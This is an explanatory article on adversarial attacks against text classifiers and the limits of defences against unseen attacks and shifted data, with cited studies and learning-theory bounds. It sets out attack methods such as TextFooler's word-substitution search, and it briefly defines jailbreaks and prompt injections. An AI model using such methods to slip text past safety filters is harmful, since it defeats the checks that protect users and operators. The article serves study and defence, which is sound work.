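# Why text defences built on known attacks struggle with new attacks and new data

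## How text attacks work and what makes one new

A text classifier is a program that labels writing, for example marking an email as spam or not spam, a review as favourable or hostile, or a comment as acceptable or abusive. Email services and social networks run classifiers on more text than any staff could read, and companies that offer language models put similar filters around those models. Anyone whose text would be blocked has a reason to rewrite it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a model err, although a human reader would give it the same label as before. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) point out in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that spammers were misspelling words to get readable messages past mail filters long before researchers studied such attacks.

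Here is one film review with three kinds of alteration.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness |
| Misspelling | A triumph, relentless and beuatiful in its downbeat darkness |
| Synonym | A triumph, relentless and gorgeous in its downbeat darkness |
| Paraphrase | Its darkness is downbeat, but this relentless, beautiful film is a triumph |

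The misspelling is a real example from Pruthi and colleagues, in which the two swapped letters changed a classifier's output from positive to negative. The last two rows are invented examples and might not fool a given model. An attacker has to search for an alteration that works, which is harder for text than for images.

### Searching without a slope to follow

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each one by a tiny amount. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change for each pixel that most increases the model's error, and shifts all the pixels that way. The result is still a valid picture and looks the same. Text can't be changed this gradually, because there is no word partway between "beautiful" and "gorgeous". Models do convert words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, but a small change to one word's numbers usually produces a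 list that doesn't match any word. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) adds that limits on the change are hard to define for language. Adding the single word "not", for example, can reverse the meaning of a review.

The attacker chooses replacement words from lists. If each word in a 20-word review had 50 possible replacements, the review would have about 10<sup>34</sup> versions, far too many to try. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that searches without trying every version and that later studies use as a standard test. TextFooler needs only the label and confidence score that the model returns for each text submitted, not access to the model's internals.

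1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If F(X) is that confidence for text X, the importance of word w is F(X) − F(X without w), with an extra term when the deletion already flips the label.
2. Take the most important word and collect the 50 words whose embeddings lie closest to it.
3. Drop candidates that are a different part of speech, or that move the whole sentence too far from the original on an automatic similarity score.
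4. If any remaining candidate flips the label, keep the one closest in meaning and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues ran this attack against BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge short film reviews. It cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, replacing about 17% of the words and using an average of 166 queries per review.

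This kind of search is greedy: it locks in one replacement before considering the next, so it can miss combinations that need fewer changes. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids locking in replacements, and it uses only the model's label, without a confidence score. The attack starts from a clumsy text that already fools the model. It then repeatedly proposes a new synonym at a random altered position, favouring proposals that stay close to the original and that touch positions where earlier changes flipped the label. With 50 queries per short film review, it succeeded against a GPT-4o model 72% of the time.

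Attackers who can see a model's internals have returned to using gradients. The method in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* cut one classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%, and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes the discreteness of text as only a temporary roadblock.

### The main families

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) lists the current kinds of attack, and five of them matter here.

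- **Character edits** insert, delete or swap letters, or replace them with lookalikes.
- **Word substitution** exchanges whole words for supposed equivalents. TextFooler finds them among neighbouring embeddings, while BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, has a second copy of BERT propose words that fit the context.
- **Paraphrase** recasts the sentence while keeping its sense.
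- **Jailbreaks** are prompts that lead a language model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse.
- **Prompt injections** are instructions hidden in data that a language model processes, such as a web page or an email, and meant to redirect its behaviour.

Even the crudest of these attacks does a lot of damage. Pruthi and colleagues changed only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, because people can easily read words edited this way, and tried every permitted edit. A single edit per review cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

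Paraphrase attacks used to require a purpose-built model. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a model to rewrite a sentence into a chosen grammatical form. The training data was millions of sentence pairs made by translating Czech text back into English. When crowdworkers rated 100 of the model's outputs, 18% of the ratings were "no paraphrase". Any current language model can paraphrase a whole paragraph on request, and with better results.

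### When the altered text means something else

A text is an adversarial example only if a human reader would still give it its original label, but attack programs check this condition only by proxy. Many synonym attacks that are counted as successful fail it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one, and its "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". It is hard to call it a mistake that the model's prediction then changed from positive to negative.

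Dictionaries list synonyms by sense, but attack programs that substitute synonyms ignore the sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of "urge", which is a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements made by an attack that draws on WordNet, a lexical database. Only 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used, and 75% were synonyms of it in another sense.

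Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) gave the most quoted figure, which is harsher still, in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by four methods do not preserve meaning. Crowdworkers rated single replacements shown with the surrounding words, and a replacement counted as valid if its average rating reached "somewhat agree" that the meaning survived. About 24% of TextFooler's replacements passed. The researchers then required every replacement in a text to be valid and treated the replacements as independent, so a text with three of them has a 0.24³, or 1.4%, chance of passing. Averaging over the number of replacements TextFooler makes gave a pass rate of about 4%.

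That standard is strict and differs slightly from the definition's, since a review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly favourable. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether readers still gave texts their original label, using 378 participants and nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. Readers gave 28% of the attacked texts a different label from the original. But they also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the untouched texts, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points. Results varied widely by attack. Readers labelled 86% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which is statistically indistinguishable from the originals, and 71% of BERT-Attack's. For two other attacks the figure was 55% each, little better than chance.

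Newer attacks have not solved this problem for short texts. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label the output of their own attack and four others. The volunteers' labels matched the originals for 63–70% of short film reviews and 64–91% of long ones. Paraphrases by language models seem to preserve meaning better. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and models rewrote statements to fool a classifier that separates truthful statements from deceptive ones. The researchers then checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and discarded 70 of the 293 human rewrites left at that stage and none of the models'.

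Accuracy under attack, the usual measure of robustness, counts every flipped label as the model's error, even when the new label is correct because the attack changed the text's meaning. Models therefore look less robust than they are, especially under attacks that often change the meaning. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until human judges agreed that the meaning survived, its success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The true figure for valid attacks is probably somewhat higher because, as Hauser and colleagues note, limits this tight also exclude some replacements that people accept.

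Clumsy attacks can still do harm. Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose readers spotted 60% of the machine-altered texts, argue that an altered text is no real threat if readers suspect the alteration. That holds for fake news, which has to convince its readers, but not for the pirated documents that Morris and colleagues mention, because their readers know about the alteration and don't mind. The argument hardly applies to jailbreaks, which have no original label to preserve and succeed if the model produces the forbidden content.

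### Three ways to defend

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it learns to answer them correctly. In the simplest version, the defender runs a known attack such as TextFooler, labels the results correctly and adds them to the training data. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) makes the common criticism that this method requires prior knowledge of attacks and protects mostly against the attacks used in training.

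Certified defences rely on proof rather than examples of attacks. The defender specifies a perturbation set, which contains every altered version of a text that an attacker may use, and a certificate proves that the prediction stays the same for all of them. This covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay inside the set. Choosing the set is the weak point. All but one of the certified defences reviewed in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) assumed that the defender knows how the attacker generates synonyms.

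Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a separate detector in front of it to label each input as attacked or normal. The operator can then block flagged text, send it to a person, or pass it to a restoration step that rewrites it so that the classifier labels it correctly. *TextShield* (2023) combines a detector with a corrector because detection alone does not give the attacked sentence a correct label.

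Critics often call these defences "supervised", a term that fits trained detectors better than certificates. A trained detector is supervised in the strict sense because it learns from texts that someone has labelled as attacked or normal. A certificate needs no labelled attacks. It resembles a supervised defence only in that someone must specify the permitted changes in advance. An attack that makes other changes escapes it, much as an unfamiliar attack can escape a detector.

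### Two kinds of novelty

An attack is unseen if the defence was built without examples or a description of it. How much this matters depends on which part of the attack is new. Morris and colleagues separate an attack's search procedure from the limits on the texts it may produce. When they combined TextFooler's limits with a different search procedure, the success rate on film reviews rose from 91% to 95%. A better search over the same synonyms still produces texts from the same perturbation set, so a certificate for that set still holds, but a paraphraser produces texts outside the set, which the certificate does not cover.

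A trained detector has less protection because it depends on traces left by known attacks. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the words that attacks inserted and removed occurred in a classifier's training data. On news stories, the median word TextFooler inserted had occurred 18 times, compared with 736 times for the median word it removed. For BERT-Attack, the figures were 344 and 585. A detector that had learned from TextFooler to look for rare words would have a much weaker signal for detecting BERT-Attack, even though both attacks only swap words.

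In the second kind of novelty, the attack stays the same but the text changes. A company might build its detector on film reviews and then run it on news or legal correspondence. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the texts a model was trained on and those it is used on. It changes the traces an attack leaves. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler, when attacking BERT, replaced 6% of the words in long film reviews and 22% of the words in news items. Unaltered text can also cause errors. Specialist vocabulary that would be suspicious in a film review is routine in a contract, so a detector can wrongly flag a contract that nobody has attacked.

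### Counting the alarms

These two failures affect different metrics. A new attack method tends to lower the true positive rate, which is the share of attacks that a detector flags. A change in ordinary text can raise the false positive rate, which is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and the true positive rate (R), 2PR / (P + R), and is high only when both are high. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random normal input, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

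Papers often report these figures on test sets where half the inputs are attacks, but attacks are much rarer in real traffic. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 inputs are attacks, and that a detector catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones (1% of the 999,000 normal inputs), so only about 9% of its alarms are right and its F1 is 0.16. With the same detection and false positive rates, its F1 would be 0.97 on a balanced test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 normal inputs. AUC would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half the alarms in the first case to be right.

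If the ordinary text changes so that the false positive rate rises to 5%, false alarms grow to 49,950 and fewer than 2% of alarms are correct. The operator will notice that within a day. If instead a new attack method cuts the true positive rate from 95% to 50%, the detector misses 500 attacks rather than 50, but the total number of alarms drops by only 4%, from 10,940 to 10,490, which the operator could mistake for a quiet day.

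## Why robustness to known attacks need not extend to unknown ones

A defender can test a classifier only against available attacks. Learning theory can be used to partly determine how far the results apply to other attacks. It starts from a precise definition of robustness.

Let N(x) be the perturbation set of a text x, including x itself, under a threat model N, which states what the attacker knows and can do. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, with 0 for a perfect answer and higher values for worse ones. The adversarial risk of a model f is

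L<sub>N</sub>(f) = E max<sub>x′ ∈ N(x)</sub> ℓ(f(x′), y)

where y is the correct label and E is the average over the texts that the model meets. Only the worst version of each text counts. If a review has three permitted versions with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, it adds 0.9 to the average, however well the model handles the other two.

This attacker picks a new alteration for every text, because the maximum is taken inside the average. Many jailbreakers instead find one string that works and paste it into every request. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) models an attacker who commits to alterations before seeing the texts, by averaging first and then taking the maximum. Suppose two alterations each fool a model on a different half of all texts. An attacker who chooses text by text always succeeds, while one who commits to a single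 alteration succeeds half the time. The results below concern the attacker who chooses text by text.

### Splitting the gap

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call the threat model that the defender trains against the source, S, and the one that the attacker actually uses the target, T. The defender can measure L̂<sub>S</sub>, the average worst-case loss on the training texts, but wants to know L<sub>T</sub>. The difference between them has two parts:

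L<sub>T</sub> − L̂<sub>S</sub> = (L<sub>T</sub> − L<sub>S</sub>) + (L<sub>S</sub> − L̂<sub>S</sub>)

The sampling gap, L<sub>S</sub> − L̂<sub>S</sub>, arises because a model trained on a limited number of texts may do worse on new ones, even against the same attacks. More training texts usually shrink it. The threat-model gap, L<sub>T</sub> − L<sub>S</sub>, is the difference in loss between two sets of alterations to the same texts, so it can remain even with unlimited data. If the training loss L̂<sub>S</sub> is 0.10, L<sub>S</sub> is 0.13 and L<sub>T</sub> is 0.60, 0.03 of the total gap comes from sampling and 0.47 from the change of threat model. Theorists have derived a related decomposition for the adversarial training of language models.

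When T lies inside S, L<sub>T</sub> can't exceed L<sub>S</sub>, because the maximum over a smaller set can't be larger. For example, a model's risk when attackers may swap one synonym per review is never higher than its risk when they may swap up to three. When T contains S and other alterations too, L<sub>T</sub> is at least as large as L<sub>S</sub>, and the definition doesn't limit the difference. A single extra alteration that fools the model on every text raises L<sub>T</sub> to its maximum.

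The effect of the extra alterations varies greatly, at least for images. Dai and colleagues trained an image classifier against small changes to pixel values, and it classified 66.7% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy was 66.5% when attackers could also recolour the image, but 0.8% when they could combine the pixel changes with slight warping instead. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, had earlier found that existing image defences gave little robustness to attacks that their designers had not trained against.

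### A bound on the threat-model gap

Dai and colleagues limit the gap by looking at what happens inside the model. They split f into a feature extractor h, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g, which turns those numbers into a prediction. The variation of h under a threat model N is

V(h,N) = E max<sub>x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x)</sub> ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖

This is the distance between the two permitted versions of a text whose features lie furthest apart, averaged over texts. Two constants complete the bound. The loss changes by at most ρ for each unit of change in the model's output, and the output changes by at most σ for each unit of change in the features. Then, whenever T contains S,

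L<sub>T</sub> − L<sub>S</sub> ≤ ρ · σ · V(h,T)

The proof is short.

1. For a single text, the gap is the worst loss in T minus the worst loss in S. It can't exceed the largest difference in loss between any version in T and any version in S.
2. That difference in loss is at most ρ times the difference between the model's two outputs.
3. The difference between the outputs is at most σ times the distance between the two versions' features.
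4. Both versions belong to T, because S lies inside T, so their features are no further apart than the two most distant versions in T. Averaging over texts gives V(h,T).

Some invented numbers show how quickly the guarantee can weaken. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, ρ = 1, σ = 2, and the model's risk under its training attacks is 0.15. If attackers use a longer list of synonyms than the defender did, and V(h,T) is 0.05, the gap is at most 1 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, so the risk is at most 0.25. If attackers can also misspell words, and V(h,T) rises to 0.40, the gap is at most 0.80 and the risk could be as high as 0.95. Because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway, this bound guarantees almost nothing. The model may still do well, since a large upper bound is not evidence that it will fail.

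S doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound in the synonym example stays at 0.10 even if the attacker uses exactly the attacks from training and the true gap is zero. Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter bound. For each version of a text in T, they find the distance to the version in S with the closest features. They then take the largest of these distances for each text, average it over texts, and multiply by ρσ. The result is zero when T equals S.

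In this tighter bound, how new an attack is depends on how far the features of its texts are from those of the nearest text in S. A better search over the same synonyms adds nothing to the bound, but a review containing the misspelling "beuatiful" could add a lot.

### What the defender can't measure

To compute V(h,T), the defender would have to search T for the two versions whose features lie furthest apart. The defender doesn't know T, so can measure only V(h,S). Dai and colleagues connect the two by assuming that there is an expansion function, s, which increases with its input, approaches zero as its input does, and satisfies V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor that the chosen kind of model can represent. If such a function exists, the gap is at most ρσ · s(V(h,S)), and the defender can lower that limit without knowing T by training the features to move less under S. With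 s(v) = 3v and the constants above, a V(h,S) of 0.05 limits the gap to 0.30, and halving V(h,S) halves the limit.

The result then depends on whether an expansion function exists. Dai and colleagues prove that one does for linear feature extractors when both threat models limit the size of changes to pixel values, provided that the extractor doesn't nearly ignore any direction of change. A large change is then a small one scaled up, so the response to small changes limits the response to large ones. They also show that no expansion function exists when S contains only the unaltered input, because V(h,S) is then zero for every model while V(h,T) can be greater than zero.

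Their argument also applies to some text defences that do train against attacks. For example, a classifier might first replace every word with a code for its synonym group. Swapping words within a group leaves the features unchanged, so V(h,S) is exactly zero. A misspelled word belongs to no group, so the features change and V(h,T) is positive. Since s(0) must be zero, no expansion function can relate the two. Even perfect stability under synonym swaps therefore doesn't limit how much misspellings can change the features, because misspellings are a different kind of change.

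In experiments that used only images, Dai and colleagues added a penalty on V(h,S) to adversarial training. One classifier's accuracy against warping rose from 0.8% to 34.4%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Another model's accuracy on unaltered images fell further, from 85.9% to 72.7%. The penalty can therefore help when the source and target attacks are closely enough related.

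The bound did poorly as a forecast. The researchers estimated expansion functions from hundreds of saved models and used them to predict the loss under new attacks. In one case they predicted a loss of 7.86, but the true loss was 0.93, no higher than under the training attack. In another they predicted 1.16, but the true loss was 1.51, so the supposed upper limit was too low. A function fitted to a sample of models is only an estimate, so the limit it gives may not hold for a new attack.

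All of this assumes that T contains S, which doesn't fit a defender who trains on synonyms and faces an attacker who only misspells words. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It bounds the difference between the two risks by adding up how far each attack can move the model's output scores from their values on the original input. If synonym swaps move them by 0.05 on average and misspellings by 0.30, and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit, the risks differ by at most 0.35 plus a sampling allowance, which is about 0.04 for 1,000 texts, 95% confidence and a loss between 0 and 1. The defender still needs the misspelling attack to measure the 0.30, and these experiments, too, used images.

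### Learning without a specified perturbation set

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, ask whether a defender could learn from contact with an attacker instead of specifying a perturbation set. Some contact is necessary, because ordinary texts don't contain enough information. An example adapted from Lechner, Pathak and Urner's (2023) *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* shows this.

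Suppose a classifier gives each review a score and calls it positive if the score is above a cutoff. Unaltered negative reviews score −3 and unaltered positive ones score +3. An attacker can raise a negative review's score by up to a, and lower a positive review's score by up to b. A safe cutoff lies between −3 + a and 3 − b. If a is 1 and b is 4.99, it lies between −2 and −1.99. If a is 4 and b is 1.99, it lies between 1 and 1.01. The unaltered reviews are identical in both cases, so even a million of them aren't enough to determine which cutoff is safe, and the wrong one leaves either all the positive reviews or all the negative ones open to attack.

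**A perfect attack oracle** is the most generous form of access that Montasser and colleagues consider. The defender submits a classifier and a labelled text, and the oracle either confirms that no permitted version of the text fools the classifier or returns one that does. In the example, if the oracle returns the least altered version that fools the classifier, the defender learns only whether the cutoff is too high or too low. The defender can halve the range with each query, so finding the right one of 600 slots, each 0.01 wide, takes about ten queries. If the attacker can make the slots as narrow as they like, no fixed number of queries is enough.

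The Littlestone dimension is the general measure of this difficulty. It is defined for a learner that labels texts one at a time and sees the correct label after each guess. For a class of classifiers, it is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some classifier in the class labels every text correctly. Montasser and colleagues prove that a defender with a perfect oracle can learn a robust classifier against any perturbation set if and only if this number is finite.

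Their simplest algorithm queries the oracle about each training text in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a version that fools the classifier, the algorithm adds that version to the training data with its correct label and updates the classifier. It stops once it completes a full pass without a failure. The number of queries is roughly the number of training texts times the Littlestone dimension, so 10,000 texts and a dimension of 100 would take about a million queries. A more elaborate algorithm can need far fewer training texts, but its number of queries can grow exponentially with the complexity of the class. For some classes, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the Littlestone dimension, even if the defender knows the distribution of ordinary texts perfectly.

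The bigger obstacle is the oracle. To confirm that even a 20-word review is safe, it may have to rule out an attack in every one of the review's roughly 10<sup>34</sup> synonym versions. Montasser and colleagues accept that perfect oracles are generally intractable. Building one also requires somebody to specify the perturbation set it uses.

**An imperfect attacker** is a more realistic resource. This is an ordinary attack program, such as TextFooler, that may miss alterations that would work. The defender runs the program against a classifier, updates the classifier after each successful attack, and keeps the version that survives a long enough run. The resulting guarantee covers future attacks by the same program, as long as the program doesn't change and some classifier in the class can resist it. A different program may succeed far more often. This theorem is the closest in the paper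 to what defenders do when they train on the output of a known attack, and its guarantee doesn't cover unseen attacks.

**Live interaction** does cover unseen attacks. The attacker knows the current classifier and may change methods at any time. After each successful attack, the defender sees the altered text, learns its correct label and updates the classifier. However long this continues, the number of successful attacks need never exceed the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers the defender chooses from. But the defender has to notice every success and label it correctly, and the class has to contain a classifier that resists the attacker perfectly. The limit may also be too high to be useful in practice. A class of k classifiers has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ k. For a model the size of the smaller standard BERT, with about 110 million parameters of 32 bits each,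 this formula gives an upper limit of about 3.5 billion successful attacks.

Lechner and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know the true perturbation set but knows a family that includes it. The family is nested if each set contains the one before it, as with "up to one misspelling", "up to two misspellings" and so on. If the family is nested and some classifier in the class handles the true set without error, ordinary labelled texts are enough to learn a robust classifier from any class with finite VC dimension, a weaker measure of complexity. The defender trains against the largest set in the family that still allows zero training error. That set contains the true one, so robustness to it covers the real attacks. A family that mixes limits on misspellings with limits on synonym swaps isn't nested, and the defender may then need an oracle.

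Another option is to let the classifier refuse to answer. Lechner and colleagues penalise refusals only on unaltered texts. In the cutoff example, the classifier could label reviews scoring −3 or below negative, label those scoring +3 or above positive, and refuse to label the rest. It would then never mislabel an altered review, whatever a and b are, and would still answer on every ordinary one. The refusals serve the same purpose as a detector, without the classifier having to learn about any particular attack.

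No general theorem yet covers the cases between a guarantee for one attack program and a guarantee that needs a perfect oracle. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), a thesis that restates the results on unknown perturbation sets, still lists it as an open question under what conditions robustness extends to an attacker different from the one used in training.

### When the ordinary text changes

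The classifier that refuses scores between −3 and +3 works only while ordinary reviews stay outside that range. If people start writing more measured reviews that score 1, it will refuse them all, although nobody has attacked it. In the notation above, moving from texts D to texts D′ adds a third part to the gap: the risk L<sub>T</sub> on D′ minus the risk L<sub>T</sub> on D.

In the simplest kind of shift, the mix of texts, p(x), changes while the correct label for any text, p(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 2% of personal emails and 30% of invoices. If invoices grow from 1% of the traffic to 40%, its error rate rises from 2.3% to 13.2%, with no change in the filter or in what counts as spam.

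A shift in the data can also expose a rule that was wrong from the start. Suppose most of the abusive comments in a training set came from a forum whose users write in a particular dialect. A classifier may learn to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse. That rule works on the training data but fails on harmless comments in the same dialect. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that this can happen even when a stable feature, such as abusive wording, predicts the label perfectly.

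Nagarajan and colleagues trace the problem, for linear classifiers, to two kinds of imbalance in the data. The first is geometric. A classifier that puts some weight on dialect already gets most comments right, and needs the wording only to correct the exceptions. This takes smaller weights than sorting every comment by its wording, and standard training favours small weights. The second is statistical, and affects the course of training. Dialect helps with most comments, so the classifier picks it up early, and later unlearns it very slowly because little error remains to drive the correction. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they added an artificial feature that agreed with the label in part of the training data and always disagreed with it in the test data. The stronger the agreement in training, the lower the test accuracy.

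A detector can likewise come to rely on differences between datasets if its attacks come from some datasets and its normal texts from others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this reliance in detectors of malicious prompts. A proposed remedy, invariant risk minimisation, trains on several sources and penalises relationships between features and labels that change from one source to another. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) found that this method rejected misleading features in every type of text-classification problem tested, even when the sources differed little, though features that carried real meaning required careful tuning of the penalty. The method only works if the misleading relationship varies between sources, so it can't identify dialect as a shortcut if dialect is associated with abuse in all of them.

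Robustness can persist on new data, however. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained image classifiers on several domains and tested them on one left out of training. Both certified robustness and robustness measured by attacks carried over to the new domain. The visual similarity of the domains did little to predict how well they carried over.

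## Adversarial training on known attacks

Montasser and colleagues' guarantee for an imperfect attacker describes a loop: run an attack, correct the model, repeat. Adversarial training is the practical form of that loop. The defender looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min<sub>θ</sub> E max<sub>x′ ∈ N(x)</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x′), y)

Everything after the first "min" is the adversarial risk defined earlier. Training alternates between two loops.

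1. The inner loop holds the model fixed and searches each text's perturbation set for the version with the highest loss.
2. The outer loop holds those versions fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss on them.

The loops have to repeat because each correction changes which version is worst. In the earlier example of a review whose three versions have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the first search returns the third. An update might lower its loss to 0.3 but raise another version's to 0.5, and the next search should find that one. A weak search that stops at the version with a loss of 0.2 leaves the 0.9 version out of training. Most defenders also train on the unaltered texts so that the model doesn't get worse at its normal task.

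### Two ways to run the inner loop

**Searching for words** produces real texts. An attack such as TextFooler approximates the exact maximum with a search, but it is slow because it queries the model many times per text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) rejected adversarial training for this reason, describing a search at every training step as "prohibitively slow".

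In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) found that TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 long film reviews. At that rate, one pass over their 20,000 training reviews would take four days. Their own attack, A2T, took 5,988 seconds on the same 1,000 reviews. It ranks all the words in a text with one gradient calculation instead of deleting them one at a time, and it checks similarity of meaning with a smaller model. They also ran the attack once per epoch (a full pass through the training data) rather than at every update, and added altered texts equal to only 20% of the dataset. Larger shares did not make the model more robust.

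**Perturbing embeddings** avoids the search for words. Let X be a text's embeddings, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The inner loop adds a perturbation δ to X and looks for

max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(X + δ), y)

where ε limits the size of the perturbation. The defender can follow the gradient here, as an attacker on images would. Projected gradient descent, the usual method, starts from a small δ and repeats the step

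δ ← Π(δ + α g / ‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step size, and Π shrinks any δ that has grown beyond ε.

Training time differs greatly between methods. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) reports times for training BERT for four epochs on long film reviews. Ordinary training took 79 minutes, training with embedding perturbations took 158, and A2T took about 1,600.

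Word search trains on texts that an attacker could send, but they all come from one program's word lists. Embedding perturbations don't depend on a word list, but most of the points they reach match no text. They also keep the same number of tokens in the same order, so they don't cover paraphrases or jailbreaks that append a string to a request. Embedding training can protect against those attacks only if the model generalises, which the training objective doesn't guarantee.

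### What the early classifier studies found

In 2021, Li and colleagues compared ten existing defences and a new one of their own under the same rules. All the defences protected a BERT classifier. Attackers could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% of those in a long film review, with up to 50 candidate replacements per word. No defence could use the attacker's synonym list. The figures below are percentages of texts classified correctly.

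| Training | News, unaltered | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Films, TextFooler | Films, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added once | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB (embeddings, small ε) | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ (embeddings, no ε) | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

The new method, FreeLB++, removes the limit on perturbation size from FreeLB, an earlier form of embedding training, and takes more steps. With plain projected gradient descent, raising this limit, ε, from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy on news under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2%. Earlier researchers had kept ε tiny because they were mainly trying to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Even the best model in the table misclassifies about half the news items under TextFooler.

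The benchmark also tested defences whose synonym list differed from the attacker's. Two of them, DNE and ASCC, train on blends of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. With the attacker's own list, they classified 44.9% and 39.0% of news items correctly under TextFooler. With a different list, the figures fell to 28.7% and 28.2%. Ordinary training gives 19.1%, so each defence lost more than half of its gain. This happened although the lists overlapped substantially. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms.

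Altinisik and colleagues reached nearly the opposite ranking a year later. They trained BERT in seven ways and ran four word-substitution attacks against each version. Against models trained on long film reviews, the attacks succeeded 63.8% of the time on average after ordinary training, 59.5% after training on A2T, and 66.2% after training with projected gradient descent on embeddings. The most likely explanation is the size of the perturbations. Altinisik and colleagues capped ε, the perturbation size, at 0.003 and took three steps, while FreeLB++ had no cap and took ten steps on film reviews and thirty on news.

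Back-translation, which uses no attacks, had the lowest average on long reviews, 41.6%. It adds copies of the training texts that a program has translated into another language and back. On short reviews it did about as well as training on attacks, with 56.5% against 56.1% for A2T. Some of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come simply from showing the model more ways to phrase the same thing.

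The 2022 study also tested the models on ordinary text from a different source. BERT trained on short film reviews correctly classified 87.1% of reviews from Yelp, a site for rating businesses. Embedding training raised this to 88.2%, whereas A2T lowered it to 83.6% and training on BERT-Attack to 80.4%. Substituted words sometimes change a text's meaning, and the defender then trains the model on a wrong label. Yoo and Qi had found that A2T improved accuracy on a second dataset in six of eight comparisons, but they too found that it lowered accuracy on Yelp for BERT trained on short film reviews.

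### Training on one attack and testing on another

Most early papers tested a model only on the attack used to train it. Yoo and Qi trained one BERT model on A2T, which replaces words with synonyms from a table of embeddings, and another on a variant in which a separate BERT model proposes the replacements. They then tested both models against both attacks. On long film reviews, training on A2T cut A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7%, but training on the variant cut it only to 34.5%. The variant's success rate fell from 76.6% to 48.3% after training on the variant and to 61.7% after training on A2T.

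Some protection carried over, but how much depended on the task. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, training on A2T cut A2T's success rate from 53.3% to 15.6%, but cut the variant's only from 77.9% to 76.7%.

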